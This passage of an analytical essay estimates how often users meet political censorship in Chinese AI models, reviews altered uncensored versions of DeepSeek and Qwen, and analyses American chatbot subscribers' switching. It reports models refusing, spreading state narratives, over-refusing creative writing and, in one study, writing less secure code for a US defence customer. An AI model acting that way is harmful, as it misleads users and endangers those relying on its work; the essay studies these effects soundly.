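Most people learn little about the restriction from everyday use. How often they encounter it depends partly on how often they discuss politics with a chatbot. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often users do so in 4.3 million conversations from 2023 to 2025, drawn from three public collections. Zu used language models to identify user messages about public power or government, and counted a conversation as political if it contained at least one.

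By that definition, 3.9% of the conversations were political. The rate was 3.3% in WildChat, collected from free ChatGPT services whose users agreed to share their data, and 3.9% in LMSYS-Chat, collected from a website for comparing models. It was 18.7% in ShareChat, which contains conversations that people chose to publish through a link, and people presumably publish the more interesting ones. None of the three is a random sample of chatbot users, and none covers the use of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own apps.

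The definition is also broad enough to include requests for help with a benefits form or an explanation of a court ruling. In WildChat, government services made up 18.7% of the political conversations and elections only 4.8%. When Zu compared the model's labels with human judgments on 3,000 messages, the human coders judged 23% of the messages the model had marked as political to be non-political. The true share may therefore be somewhat lower than 3.9%.

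Very few of these conversations can have touched on subjects that Beijing restricts. Zu has no category for them, so the share has to be assumed. The number of conversations a user has for each refusal on such a subject is then

1 ÷ (political share × restricted share × refusal rate)

Suppose that 1% of political conversations concern a restricted subject, and that the model refuses in 36% of those, as DeepSeek did with Pan and Xu's Chinese questions. Since 3.9% of all conversations are political, about one conversation in 7,100 would contain a refusal (0.039 × 0.01 × 0.36 ≈ 0.00014). A person who starts 300 conversations a year would see one every 24 years or so, on average. Refusals would be an even smaller share of messages, since a conversation can contain many.

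| Restricted subjects as a share of political conversations (assumed) | Model refuses 36% | Model refuses 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 71,000 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 7,100 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 1,400 | 600 |
| 10% | 710 | 300 |

*Conversations per visible refusal, rounded, if 3.9% of conversations are political. The political share comes from Zu, and the refusal rates from Pan and Xu and from the East Asia Forum article.*

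The assumed share of political conversations that involve restricted subjects matters more than the disputed refusal rate. Replacing 36% with 85% slightly more than doubles how often refusals occur, but nobody knows the restricted share to within a factor of ten. Refusals are still uncommon across most of the table. Under the first set of assumptions, a user who has 300 conversations a year has about a 4% chance of meeting at least one refusal in that year. The chance rises to 39% if restricted subjects make up 5% of political conversations and the model refuses 85% of the time.

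Those chances are calculated as if all users were alike, but a journalist in Taipei or a student from Hong Kong may run into the restriction every week, while millions of programmers never do. If the same number of refusals is concentrated among fewer people, fewer people know about the restriction from experience. The political share in WildChat also varied by location. It was 2.3% in North America and 5.8% in sub-Saharan Africa, and it was higher in countries with a closed internet (3.9%) than in those with an open one (2.9%). Zu suggests that people may turn to chatbots where other political information is scarce or censored, but also that users in such places may already be unusually political. If the first explanation is right, the people who would lose most from a censored model live where other sources of political information are poorest.

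Awareness of the censorship could be more common than this arithmetic implies, because people read about it in the news and many who tried DeepSeek in January 2025 probably asked about Tiananmen just to see what would happen. The calculation also omits the kind of over-refusal of harmless questions that annoyed DeepSeek's users in China. However, a company that builds a Chinese model into its own service encounters the restriction even less often than a chatbot user does. If Airbnb's guests talked about politics as much as Zu's users did, its 80,000 daily exchanges would produce about 11 refusals on the first set of assumptions. Since guests mostly talk about bookings, the real number must be close to zero.

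### Answers that don't look restricted

The calculation covers only refusals, which are the easiest restrictions to notice. Research that CBS News reported in October 2026 found that Alibaba's model, Qwen, does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong and repeats narratives friendly to China. In a test by Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, Qwen's answers dismissed international reports of detention facilities for Uyghurs as "baseless speculation" and called the facilities vocational training centres, the Chinese government's term. *Inside the Black Box* (2026) describes that test and another by Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that DeepSeek concealed important information about Estonia's security and added Chinese propaganda.

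Readers who already know the facts will recognise such an answer for what it is. But 64.7% of the political messages whose purpose Zu classified were requests for information or an explanation, which suggests that most of the senders did not know the facts.

Chinese models also give slanted answers to questions that have little to do with China. *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), examined how they answer questions about various countries. On politically sensitive topics, Kimi switched to Communist Party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whatever the country's relations with Beijing. When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 described a country dedicated to maintaining world peace and stability, in phrases familiar from Chinese official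 statements. Across the ten most affected topics, 24% of English answers and 59% of Mandarin answers contained significant party framing.

Many more conversations touch on foreign policy than on Tiananmen. If 10% of political conversations touched on foreign policy (again an invented figure) and 24% of the answers contained party framing, a user would receive one such answer in about 1,070 conversations. That is almost seven times as often as a refusal under the first set of assumptions above. Party framing would therefore be more common than refusals, and it is also less noticeable, although an answer as stilted as Kimi's might make some readers suspicious.

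Users may not know that they are using a Chinese model. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency's *Guided Intelligence* warns that under current EU rules, Europeans could meet Chinese government narratives in services built on Chinese models without any sign of which model is underneath. Such a person fails at the first of the five steps that lead from a restriction to its removal. Someone who blames the app's maker for a strange answer and switches to another app may end up with the same model.

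### What a lost user costs the provider

Alibaba had not removed the restrictions from Qwen's weights by October 2026, after 3 billion downloads and much bad publicity. One reason is that many of the people and companies who use the weights pay Alibaba nothing. Airbnb and DoorDash told the House committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer. In the provider's inequality, m (the yearly margin on each user) is zero for such a customer, so Alibaba would lose no revenue if Airbnb switched to an American model. It would lose some prestige, and perhaps a future customer for its cloud services.

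DeepSeek now has more revenue to lose if users leave over refusals. Suppose that 4% of its users meet a refusal in a given year, that one in ten of them leaves, and that revenue falls in proportion. On its 2025 revenue of about $7 million, DeepSeek would have lost $28,000, less than the cost of an engineer to maintain a separate version for foreigners. By September 2026 its revenue was running at $1 billion a year, so the same rate of departures would cost it $4 million a year. That might make a second version worth building, if Beijing had no objection. But this calculation overstates users' influence, because the revenue comes mainly from API customers, who have less occasion than chatbot users to ask about Chinese politics.

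The House committees believe Chinese developers, with state support, gave their models away to make other countries dependent on them and have now begun to charge. If the committees are right, foreign customers will gain some influence as they start to pay, but will also find it harder to leave. DoorDash estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model that was part of a larger system. Beijing could also cut off the supply. In October 2026 it proposed new export controls on AI, which alarmed start-ups and research institutions that rely on the open models, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026).

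The committees' main remedy is an American open-weight model that is as cheap and capable for businesses as the Chinese ones. It would also be a better test of demand than the download statistics. At present, a company that gives up Qwen for political reasons has to accept a higher price, a weaker model or less freedom to customise. If an equal American model were available, Δp and Q in the user's inequality would both be near zero, and companies would stay with Qwen only if avoiding its politics were worth less to them than the trouble of switching.

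## Versions of Chinese models with the political restrictions removed

Since early 2025, several companies have modified Chinese open-weight models to remove their political restrictions and published the modified versions, which keep most of the originals' abilities. A company that dislikes a Chinese model's politics therefore does not have to wait for an American model. Users who cannot persuade Alibaba to drop a restriction, for example, may be able to get its model without that restriction from another company. Because a modified version and its original differ in little besides their politics, they are close to the pair of products needed to test how political restrictions affect demand.

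### Two altered versions of DeepSeek R1

Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776 on 19 February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released the original R1. eWeek quotes Perplexity's team as saying that the company could not use R1's reasoning without first reducing the model's bias and censorship. The motive was at least partly commercial, because refusals make a model less useful for work that customers pay for. Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives the example of an investor who asks what would happen to Nvidia's share price if China invaded Taiwan.

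Perplexity tested the altered model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with people and language models judging how often it evaded questions, according to the model's public description, *R1 1776*. The company concluded that the alteration had not harmed the model's reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the two versions were only tenths of a point apart on three general benchmarks and about one point apart on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition (79.8 against 80.96).

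Microsoft followed with MAI-DS-R1, which GitHub (2025) announced on 17 April and let developers try for free. Microsoft wanted the model to discuss subjects that R1 would not, and to be safer. It assembled about 3,300 prompts in 11 languages on subjects that R1 blocked. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* reports that the new model answered 99.3% of the prompts R1 had blocked, and that R1 1776 did equally well. (The summary says "blocked 99.3%", an obvious slip.) Microsoft rated its own model's answers as more relevant and its general ability as equal to R1's. It also found that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at mathematics problems in Chinese, a loss that Perplexity had not reported. Microsoft had no reason to flatter a competitor, so its result for R1 1776 is the best evidence that the model did what Perplexity said.

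### The altered Qwen models of 2026

On 31 October 2026 the company Interpretic AI released an altered version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. The company had asked both versions Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese and used another language model to judge the answers. On the 113 politically sensitive questions, the judge classed 98 of the original's answers as censored (86.7%), compared with 4 of the altered version's (3.5%). *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) points out that Interpretic did not name the judge or say whether anyone had checked its verdicts. By 1 November, nobody outside the company had repeated the test, and the Qwen team had not responded.

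Six days after Interpretic's release, the American developer Nous Research published Arete-27B, its own altered version of the same model. The company's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes a test of 803 prompts in which the original model adopted the Chinese state's account in 22% of its answers and Arete did so in 0.9%. Interpretic had found a problem in 86.7% of the original model's answers, but it asked sensitive questions in Chinese. Nous drew its prompts from English-language sources and counted only answers that took the official line, so a plain refusal would not have counted.

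Hirundo, which sells a service that alters models for companies, reports a similar drop for an older Qwen model in Luria (2026), *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries*.

| Altered version (maker) | What the test counted | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1776 (Perplexity) | Unanswered prompts, out of those R1 had blocked | 100% | 0.7% |
| MAI-DS-R1 (Microsoft) | Unanswered prompts, out of those R1 had blocked | 100% | 0.7% |
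| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (Hirundo) | Answers censored or aligned with the Communist Party | 89.8% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Interpretic AI) | Answers judged censored, in Chinese | 86.7% | 3.5% |
| Arete-27B (Nous Research) | Answers adopting the Chinese state's account | 22% | 0.9% |

*Microsoft measured both versions of R1. The other makers each measured their own model. Sources: Microsoft; Luria; *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models*; Nous Research.*

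Apart from the figure for R1 1776, every result in the table comes from the company that made the altered version. An outside test by Ozerov (2026) for Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, was less favourable. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, he asked a range of models hundreds of sensitive questions. Some altered versions of Qwen leaned less towards Beijing, but he found that the original's lean "can still creep out". His results appeared on 12 October, before Interpretic and Nous released their models, so they do not show how good the newest versions are. Nous has published its prompts and grading instructions so others can check its results.

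Removing the restrictions seems to reduce a model's general ability slightly. In July 2026, the Spanish company Multiverse Computing altered Qwen 3.6 27B, a close relative of Interpretic's model. Multiverse Computing (2026) reports that the altered model matched or slightly beat the original on most benchmarks, but fell from 82.01 to 79.47 on a coding test and from 58.53 to 55.07 on an instruction-following test, so a programmer who never asks about politics would be slightly better off with the censored model.

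### Political training and insecure code

That programmer might also want the altered version for security reasons. Hirundo had Qwen3-Coder, Alibaba's programming model, write the same web application many times and changed only the customer named in the instructions. Standard attacks broke into 70% of the applications when the customer was an American defence contractor, compared with 59% when it was a Chinese one. After Hirundo altered the model, that gap was no longer statistically significant, although the American contractor's applications still did worse than a neutral customer's in another comparison.

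If political training makes code less secure, V in the user's inequality is no longer close to zero for a business with no interest in Tiananmen. The evidence is still limited. Hirundo tested one model on one task, chosen because it had shown the clearest gap of 11 tasks in a small trial, and cannot say whether the gap was deliberate. Uren (2026), in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West*, adds that a model whose lowest failure rate is 59% needs other checks whoever the customer is. In *Bias in Qwen3-Coder Model*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) called the research interesting but wanted more detail on how Hirundo had removed the bias.

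### Who uses them

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch to an altered version at almost no cost. The weights are free, the running costs are about the same, and its other software can stay as it is. Δp and S are near zero and Q is small, so even a modest V should be enough to make such a company switch.

The few available figures do not suggest that many people use these versions. R1 1776 had 57,030 downloads in one month of 2025, and people had by then made 11 further altered versions from it. That is a respectable number of downloads for a model far too large to run on an ordinary computer, but it is tiny beside the more than 3 billion that CBS News reported for Qwen, even considering that Qwen's total covers a whole family of models over several years. A count of 284 monthly downloads for MAI-DS-R1 is of little use because it may date from the days after the model's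 release.

Hosting is better documented. Most developers pay a hosting company for access to large models instead of running them themselves. OpenRouter is a marketplace for such access, and its page *MAI DS R1* shows that no provider has served Microsoft's model since 12 December 2025. Microsoft still had version 1 in its own catalogue in March 2026. In November 2026, OpenRouter's page *R1 1776* showed no price for Perplexity's model and no successor among Perplexity's later releases. R1 was long out of date by then, and developers abandon old models whether or not they have political restrictions. But if many customers had been asking for an uncensored DeepSeek model, Perplexity or Microsoft would have had a reason to remove the restrictions from DeepSeek's next one.

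Perplexity has since released models that carry restrictions of the kind it once removed. These are decision models, which are small models that judge what another AI system may answer, search for or do, and Perplexity built them on Qwen. Leybovich (2026), in *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias*, compared 496 pairs of similar requests, one about China and one about somewhere else. On a 100-point scale, Perplexity's larger model rated the request about China 16 points more deserving of restriction on average, while OpenAI's equivalent showed practically no difference. Leybovich works for Hirundo, which was releasing corrected versions of 17 such models, so the company had an interest in finding a large gap. The originals were downloaded about 1.2 million times in 30 days, and there is no sign that the people downloading them had noticed anything wrong, though Perplexity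 may not have noticed either.

Altered versions also lag behind the newest models. Multiverse Computing has continued to release them, starting with an altered DeepSeek R1, followed by *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* in December 2025 and two more models in July 2026. But by 4 December 2026, less than a month after Nous had finished altering Qwen3.8, Alibaba's Qwen team was publishing Qwen4. Anyone who wants the newest model has to accept its restrictions or wait for an altered version.

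Distrust of China also limits the market for these versions. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's view that people greatly underestimate how many companies cannot use Qwen or DeepSeek at all. Because the developers keep their training data secret, nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in the code the models write. Altering a model to talk freely about Tiananmen does not remove that worry, so many customers who object to Chinese models would reject the altered version too. The remaining customers mostly don't mind the original models' politics.

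### A substitute for pressure on the provider

Altered versions put very little market pressure on Alibaba or DeepSeek. Someone who replaces free Qwen weights with Arete was not paying Alibaba for them. A hosting company that sells access to an altered DeepSeek model may take some business from DeepSeek's own service, but it could do the same with the unaltered model, so the loss comes from giving the weights away rather than from the censorship.

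The original developer may even benefit. Perplexity says it would not have used R1 unaltered, so the alteration gained DeepSeek's technology a user. Luria cites a finding that 70% of newly adapted models start from a Chinese one, though most of these presumably have nothing to do with politics. Nous Research openly thanks companies like Alibaba for providing the raw materials. In the provider's inequality, l may fall, because the customers who most object to the restrictions can now avoid them without giving up the Chinese model.

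Because other companies release altered versions, a developer such as Alibaba does not have to decide whether to risk releasing an unrestricted model itself. The Interim Measures do not cover research and applications that serve nobody in mainland China, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no provision in them about publishing weights. Alibaba might therefore be free to release an unrestricted Qwen for foreigners, though Beijing could well object even if the rules permit it.

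Ozerov found that most recent Chinese models rarely refuse political questions, though DeepSeek's latest still often does. When he asked whether China violates human rights, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and listed the evidence. But many of the others now endorse the official position where they might once have declined to answer, which leaves users no better informed. Foreign complaints about refusals could have contributed to this change, since refusals are the defect customers notice, but Ozerov did not study the cause.

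Not all the demand for altered models comes from users. Nous mentions the American government's restrictions on federal use of Chinese models, and Luria mentions the House committees' investigation of Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash. A company that adopts a "Westernized" Qwen may be trying to satisfy Washington. In that case, American government pressure would be offsetting Chinese government pressure, with users hardly involved.

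### Missing facts and new values

Removing a model's refusals does not teach it the facts it needs to answer well. To test for these, Nous listed two to four facts that a good answer to each prompt should contain and scored the answers from 0 to 5. The original Qwen averaged 2.32 and Arete 2.98. Some of the gain probably came from facts the original already had, because contradicting a single listed fact reduced an answer's score to zero, so a model could score higher just by no longer denying what it knew.

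However, the remaining shortfall may have little to do with censorship. Two Western models of about the same size, Gemma 4 31B and Muse Glimmer 30B, scored 2.58 and 3.02 on the same test. Arete seems to have roughly as much knowledge of these subjects as a small model made elsewhere. Interpretic warns more generally that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct, as in Pan and Xu's example of Liu Xiaobo being described as a Japanese scientist. After a refusal, the user at least knows to look elsewhere, but a model that no longer refuses may invent an answer.

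People who use DeepSeek's or Alibaba's own app never see these versions. An altered model reaches ordinary users only if another company builds it into a product, as Perplexity did when it offered R1 1776 through its Sonar service. In mainland China, a public service built on one would fall under the same Measures as any other chatbot. Microsoft warns in its description of MAI-DS-R1 that answers about Chinese governance may conflict with local law, and it leaves compliance to operators. The altered models therefore mostly serve people who could already have used ChatGPT.

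Whoever alters a model also decides how it should answer afterwards. Nous says that it wanted to "reinforce Western values", and its seven categories include the state versus the free market, on which many opponents of censorship would disagree. It defends this openly, arguing that the big laboratories' models all share one worldview and that developers should build models to match their own. Even Ozerov's outside measure counts an answer as leaning towards China if it describes the government favourably by Western liberal-democratic standards, so a low score doesn't mean that a model is neutral. Altered versions add to value pluralism by giving developers more models to choose from, but customers of a service built on Arete are no more likely to know whose values it expresses than customers of one built on Qwen.

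## What American subscribers pay for and why they leave

An American who dislikes one chatbot's political answers can switch to another in a few minutes. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all have free versions, and most basic subscriptions cost about $20 a month. Federal procurement rules also put pressure on the companies, so it matters how many subscribers they would lose by complying. Nobody has measured that directly, but researchers have measured what Americans would pay to avoid other unwelcome features, how soon they cancel, and what draws them to a rival.

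### Several assistants per person

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the previous month. Zou recruited them through Prolific, an online panel, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of American AI users. The research is commercial, since Zou works for Profound, a company that helps businesses monitor how chatbots present them, but Profound has no obvious stake in which assistant ranks first.

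| Assistant | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.9% | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 95.8% | 77.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude | 79.4% | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Copilot | 78.7% | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Grok | 68.5% | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Meta AI | 77.4% | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek | 44.5% | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| Perplexity | 46.8% | 10.1% | 0.5% |

*Weighted shares of American AI users, June 2026. The main assistant is the one a person uses for most of their tasks. Source: Zou.*

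The average respondent had heard of about six of the eight assistants, so most people know of alternatives. But fewer than half had heard of DeepSeek, the only one that isn't American. Someone who wanted an assistant outside the US government's reach would find little else on this list, and DeepSeek comes with the Chinese government's restrictions.

Four in five respondents had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. Claude was the main assistant for 33% of coding but only 7% of users overall. Combining assistants is even more common among enthusiasts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed people recruited mainly from technology forums on Reddit in late 2025. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months.

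A person who subscribes to ChatGPT for writing letters and Claude for writing code can ask political questions of whichever answers them better, and keep both subscriptions. This is similar to how the Beijing students added a foreign newspaper to the domestic ones they read.

### Turning choices into dollars

Zou's survey included a choice experiment, a standard way to estimate what people would pay for a feature that isn't sold separately. Each respondent chose six times between two imaginary subscriptions, with the option of taking neither. The subscriptions differed in monthly price and in whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether the answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied the price and the features independently, so their effects can be separated.

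The analysis gives each subscription a score for its appeal:

U = β₁ × review + β₂ × training + β₃ × sponsored + β₄ × price

Each of the three features counts as 1 if the subscription has it and 0 if it does not. The coefficients (β) are the values that best account for the choices people made. If subscriptions A and B are the only options, the probability that a person chooses A is

exp(U of A) ÷ (exp(U of A) + exp(U of B))

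Dividing a feature's coefficient by the price coefficient gives the feature's value in dollars. In an invented example, human review lowers a subscription's score by 0.56, and each extra dollar lowers it by 0.05. Human review is then as bad as a price increase of 0.56 ÷ 0.05 = $11.20. A respondent would be equally likely to choose a $10 subscription with human review and a $21.20 subscription without it. If the subscription without human review cost $25, the chance of choosing it would fall to about 45%.

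Zou estimated that respondents would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers, and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. The amount for avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for nonsensitive tasks to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

These are averages from hypothetical purchases, and another survey suggests they may be too high. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) reports how 1,908 American users responded to offers of between $1 and $500 to give up every AI chatbot for a month. The average user would have wanted $124.50, but half would have accepted about $11. That $11 is roughly what Zou's respondents would pay, on average, to keep human reviewers out of their conversations. The figures are not strictly comparable, since one is a median and the other an average, and people usually demand more to give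 something up than they would pay to get it. Zou's calculation also leaves out the occasions when respondents rejected both subscriptions. Even so, one privacy feature is unlikely to be worth as much to a typical user as the whole product. The order of Zou's three features is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts.

Participants in a choice experiment also learn about each feature before they choose, which users of real products often don't. More than 80% of Zou's respondents were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations, and only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Knowing the policy was associated with using 0.34 more protective tools, such as temporary chats and deleting history, while each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17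 more. The survey can't establish whether the knowledge or the tool use came first, because people who care about privacy may also look up the policy.

Political restrictions probably resemble training more than they resemble human review or sponsored answers. Most users can't detect either restrictions or training in an ordinary conversation, and neither involves a stranger reading their words. Of the features, respondents would pay the least to avoid training. This is only an analogy, but it is a reason not to apply the $11.20 figure to censorship.

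### How long subscribers stay

People's payments are better evidence than their answers to hypothetical offers. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, used card records of 174 million American consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. The records came from the payments company Fiserv, which pays one of the four researchers as a consultant. According to *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026), the main analysis kept only months in which a person made at least 20 card payments, to be fairly sure of seeing their main card. That left 82 million people.

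In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers in Egan and colleagues' card records paid for a service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI, the maker of Grok. Nearly all of them had basic plans at $30 a month or less. Surveys give a much higher figure. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues' sample, a quarter of AI users had access to a paid subscription, which would be about one American adult in seven. That figure includes subscriptions that employers pay for, which the card figure excludes. The card records may also miss people who pay in other ways, and online survey panels probably attract keen technology users.

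Between 20% and 45% of new subscribers were still paying the same company a year later. *Paying AI users switch readily with retention rates of less than 50%* (Kitson, 2026) gives the figures by provider, and *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (凤凰网, 2026) adds the twelve-month figure for xAI.

| Time since first payment | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 77% | about 65% | about 65% | – |
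| 3 months | 65% | about 50% | about 50% | – |
| 6 months | 55% | about 40% | about 40% | – |
| 12 months | about 45% | about 30% | about 33% | 20–25% |

*Share of new American subscribers still paying the same provider. For Google, Kitson gives just over 20% and 凤凰网 25%. Sources: Kitson; 凤凰网.*

Netflix and Spotify keep close to 70% of their subscribers for a year, according to 凤凰网. The bank PNC viewed its own data more favourably, taking an average AI subscription length of seven months as a sign that many users were finding lasting value, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. That finding is compatible with OpenAI's retention figures, which imply that a new subscriber pays for about seven of the first twelve months on average.

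Someone who stops paying may have gone back to the free version, or may plan to return when they next need the paid one. Card records don't show which, or why the person cancelled, so the figures count any subscribers who left because of a political answer together with those who forgot they had signed up.

### Prices and new models

Egan and colleagues also fitted a model of demand to the payments and estimated a price elasticity of about −4.6, according to 凤凰网. At that elasticity, a company that raised its price by 10% ($2 on a $20 plan) while its rivals did not would lose about 46% of its subscribers. This loss is a model estimate, not a count of people who cancelled after a price rise.

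Awan and colleagues asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 43% said they would keep their plan, 22% would downgrade, 20% would switch to a competitor, and 14% would stop using AI tools. These answers are hypothetical too, but they show that a provider can lose revenue from users who downgrade yet remain subject to any restrictions in the product.

Subscribers also move when a rival improves. Kitson reports that when OpenAI or Anthropic released a better model, the rate at which the other company's customers switched to it rose by around 25%, and was still up 23% the next month. These figures are increases in the rate of switching, not the share of customers who switched. The number of people paying Anthropic tripled between January and April 2026. The release of Claude 4.6 in February is one possible cause. EMARKETER's *Claude's paid subscriber surge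 reveals competitive shift in consumer AI* also credits marketing and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and in March many people left ChatGPT over OpenAI's Pentagon contract.

App downloads follow a different pattern from subscriptions. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, a paper summarised by the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business, examined seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth across all the apps, with little sign that one took users from another. The likely reason for the difference is that people can add a second app for free, but a second subscription costs another $20 a month.

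Some people pay for two AI services. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, quotes the lawyer Jonathan Gropper, who compares them to a mechanic with more than one type of screwdriver. But Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services has become less common as each service has become able to do more. Having a second subscription may make the first easier to give up. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* followed Americans who were paying for ChatGPT at the end of 2025. Six months later, 72.5% of the 2,439 who also paid for Claude were still paying for ChatGPT, compared with 80.4% of the 40,857 who did not. The period includes the March departures, and people with two subscriptions may be more willing to switch anyway.

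### What easy switching gives users

Based on these findings, S, the switching cost in the user's inequality, is close to zero for many American subscribers. Egan and colleagues found that people have much weaker preferences for a particular provider than for AI in general, so Q, the rival's disadvantages, must often be small too. Even a mild dislike of a restriction could then make a subscriber leave.

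The price elasticity gives a rough estimate of how many subscribers a restriction would drive away. Suppose every subscriber to a $20 plan knew about a restriction and disliked it as much as paying another $1 a month. If no rival had the restriction, it would have the same effect as a 5% price rise, and about 23% of subscribers would leave. Egan and colleagues cite estimates that consumer subscriptions brought in about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the start of 2026, so OpenAI would lose around 14% of its revenue. Anthropic earns only about 20% of its revenue from consumers and would lose less than 5%.

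However, few subscribers would notice a political restriction, though they always notice a price rise. If one in twenty noticed the restriction, OpenAI would lose about 0.7% of its revenue and Anthropic about 0.2%. Low loyalty makes subscribers who notice more likely to leave, but it doesn't increase the number who notice.

The calculation also assumes that subscribers can switch to a rival without the restriction. If all four companies adopted the same restriction to satisfy the same federal buyer, subscribers could avoid it only by finding a foreign assistant or giving up AI, and they are much more attached to AI than to any one provider. Low loyalty therefore gives users considerable power over a company that adopts a restriction alone, but very little over a government that can get all the companies to adopt it.

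High turnover can also hide users' reasons for leaving. OpenAI already loses more than half of its new subscribers within a year. If a restriction drove away another 1%, the company could easily mistake them for people attracted by a rival's new model. It might also win them back with its next release without changing the restriction.

Switching may become harder, too. Early in 2026, Google began connecting Gemini to its users' Gmail, photos, YouTube and search history. An assistant with access to years of someone's correspondence is harder to replace than one with access only to last week's questions, so S would rise.

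### Complaints about filters

Users complain that assistants refuse too much. Awan and colleagues received 388 responses to their survey. When they asked about the most frustrating limitation of AI chatbots, 26 of 170 answers (15.3%) concerned what they call censorship. Only invented facts came up more often, in 38 answers. The researchers sorted the answers themselves, without an independent check, and describe the counts as rough.

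The examples given of censorship are excessive refusals and blocks on creative writing. A chatbot that won't write a violent scene for a novel is applying a content filter, which its maker may have adopted to avoid lawsuits, bad publicity or harm to users. That is not political censorship, so the 26 complaints don't show that anyone objected to a state-imposed restriction. Most were about ChatGPT and Claude rather than the Chinese models.

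The survey's Grok results come closest to testing whether people choose an assistant because it is permissive. Awan and colleagues asked users how much each of nine factors had mattered in their choice. Among the 26 Grok users who answered, content policy ranked first, averaging 3.69 out of 5. The researchers conclude that Grok attracts people who find other assistants too restrictive. That is plausible, but the factor was worded "censorship/content policy alignment", so someone who wanted stricter rules could also have rated it highly.

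These users rated their satisfaction with Grok at 3.50 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.78 for ChatGPT (139 users) and 3.80 for Claude (45 users). With so few Grok users, the difference could be chance. Only four of 27 paid for an individual subscription. Zou's larger survey also suggests that Grok is usually a second choice. About 20% of American AI users had used it in the past month, but fewer than 2% made it their main assistant. Permissiveness may persuade people to try a product, but those who like it mostly keep another assistant for everyday tasks.

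Despite DeepSeek's political refusals, its users were as satisfied as ChatGPT's, with an average rating of 3.78 among 40 people. Nearly all of them used it for free, and they rated it highly for technical work and research. The average would exclude anyone who had already left because of the refusals.

### The missing price of political censorship

No known study puts a dollar value on political censorship or political slant in an AI assistant, though several come close. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), participants could choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot. The left-leaning one attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, while 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Like the American newspaper readers in Gentzkow and Shapiro's study, many people preferred a source that agreed with them. But their choices show only which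 slant they preferred, not how much they would pay for it.

A Berkeley project led by Serina Chang and Jonathan Stray, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), collected people's ratings of AI answers on subjects such as abortion and immigration, but approval ratings don't show how much people would pay for an assistant. Lee and Yang (2025), in *Consumer Choices over AI Assistant Services*, registered a choice experiment with about 5,000 American adults, in which some of the hypothetical assistants come from a public body. It should show how people value an assistant provided by the government, rather than a private one the government has influenced.

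An experiment to find the missing price could use a Chinese open-weight model and a version of it with the political restrictions removed. Participants would use both for their own work for a month, without knowing which was which. The researchers would then ask what differences they had noticed, to measure awareness in ordinary use. Next, they would tell a random half of participants about the restrictions and show them how each model answered the same questions.

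Everyone would then bid real money for a subscription to each model. *PRISM-X* (2026), a study of personalised models, used a bidding method like Chen and Yang's to price a week's access to each of four assistants, but it replaced the random price with the cost of providing the service. In the new experiment, the difference between a person's two bids would be V, the value of uncensored answers. If the informed group bid $14 for the unrestricted model and $12 for the restricted one, while the uninformed group bid $13 for both, uncensored answers would be worth $2 to people who knew about the restriction and nothing in practice to those who did not.

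The researchers would also need to test an ordinary safety filter, because otherwise people who dislike all refusals might appear to object only to political ones. They would need to test slant separately from refusals, since some participants would probably bid more for a model that shared their opinions. Another version could tell some participants that a government had demanded the restriction and others that the company had chosen it.

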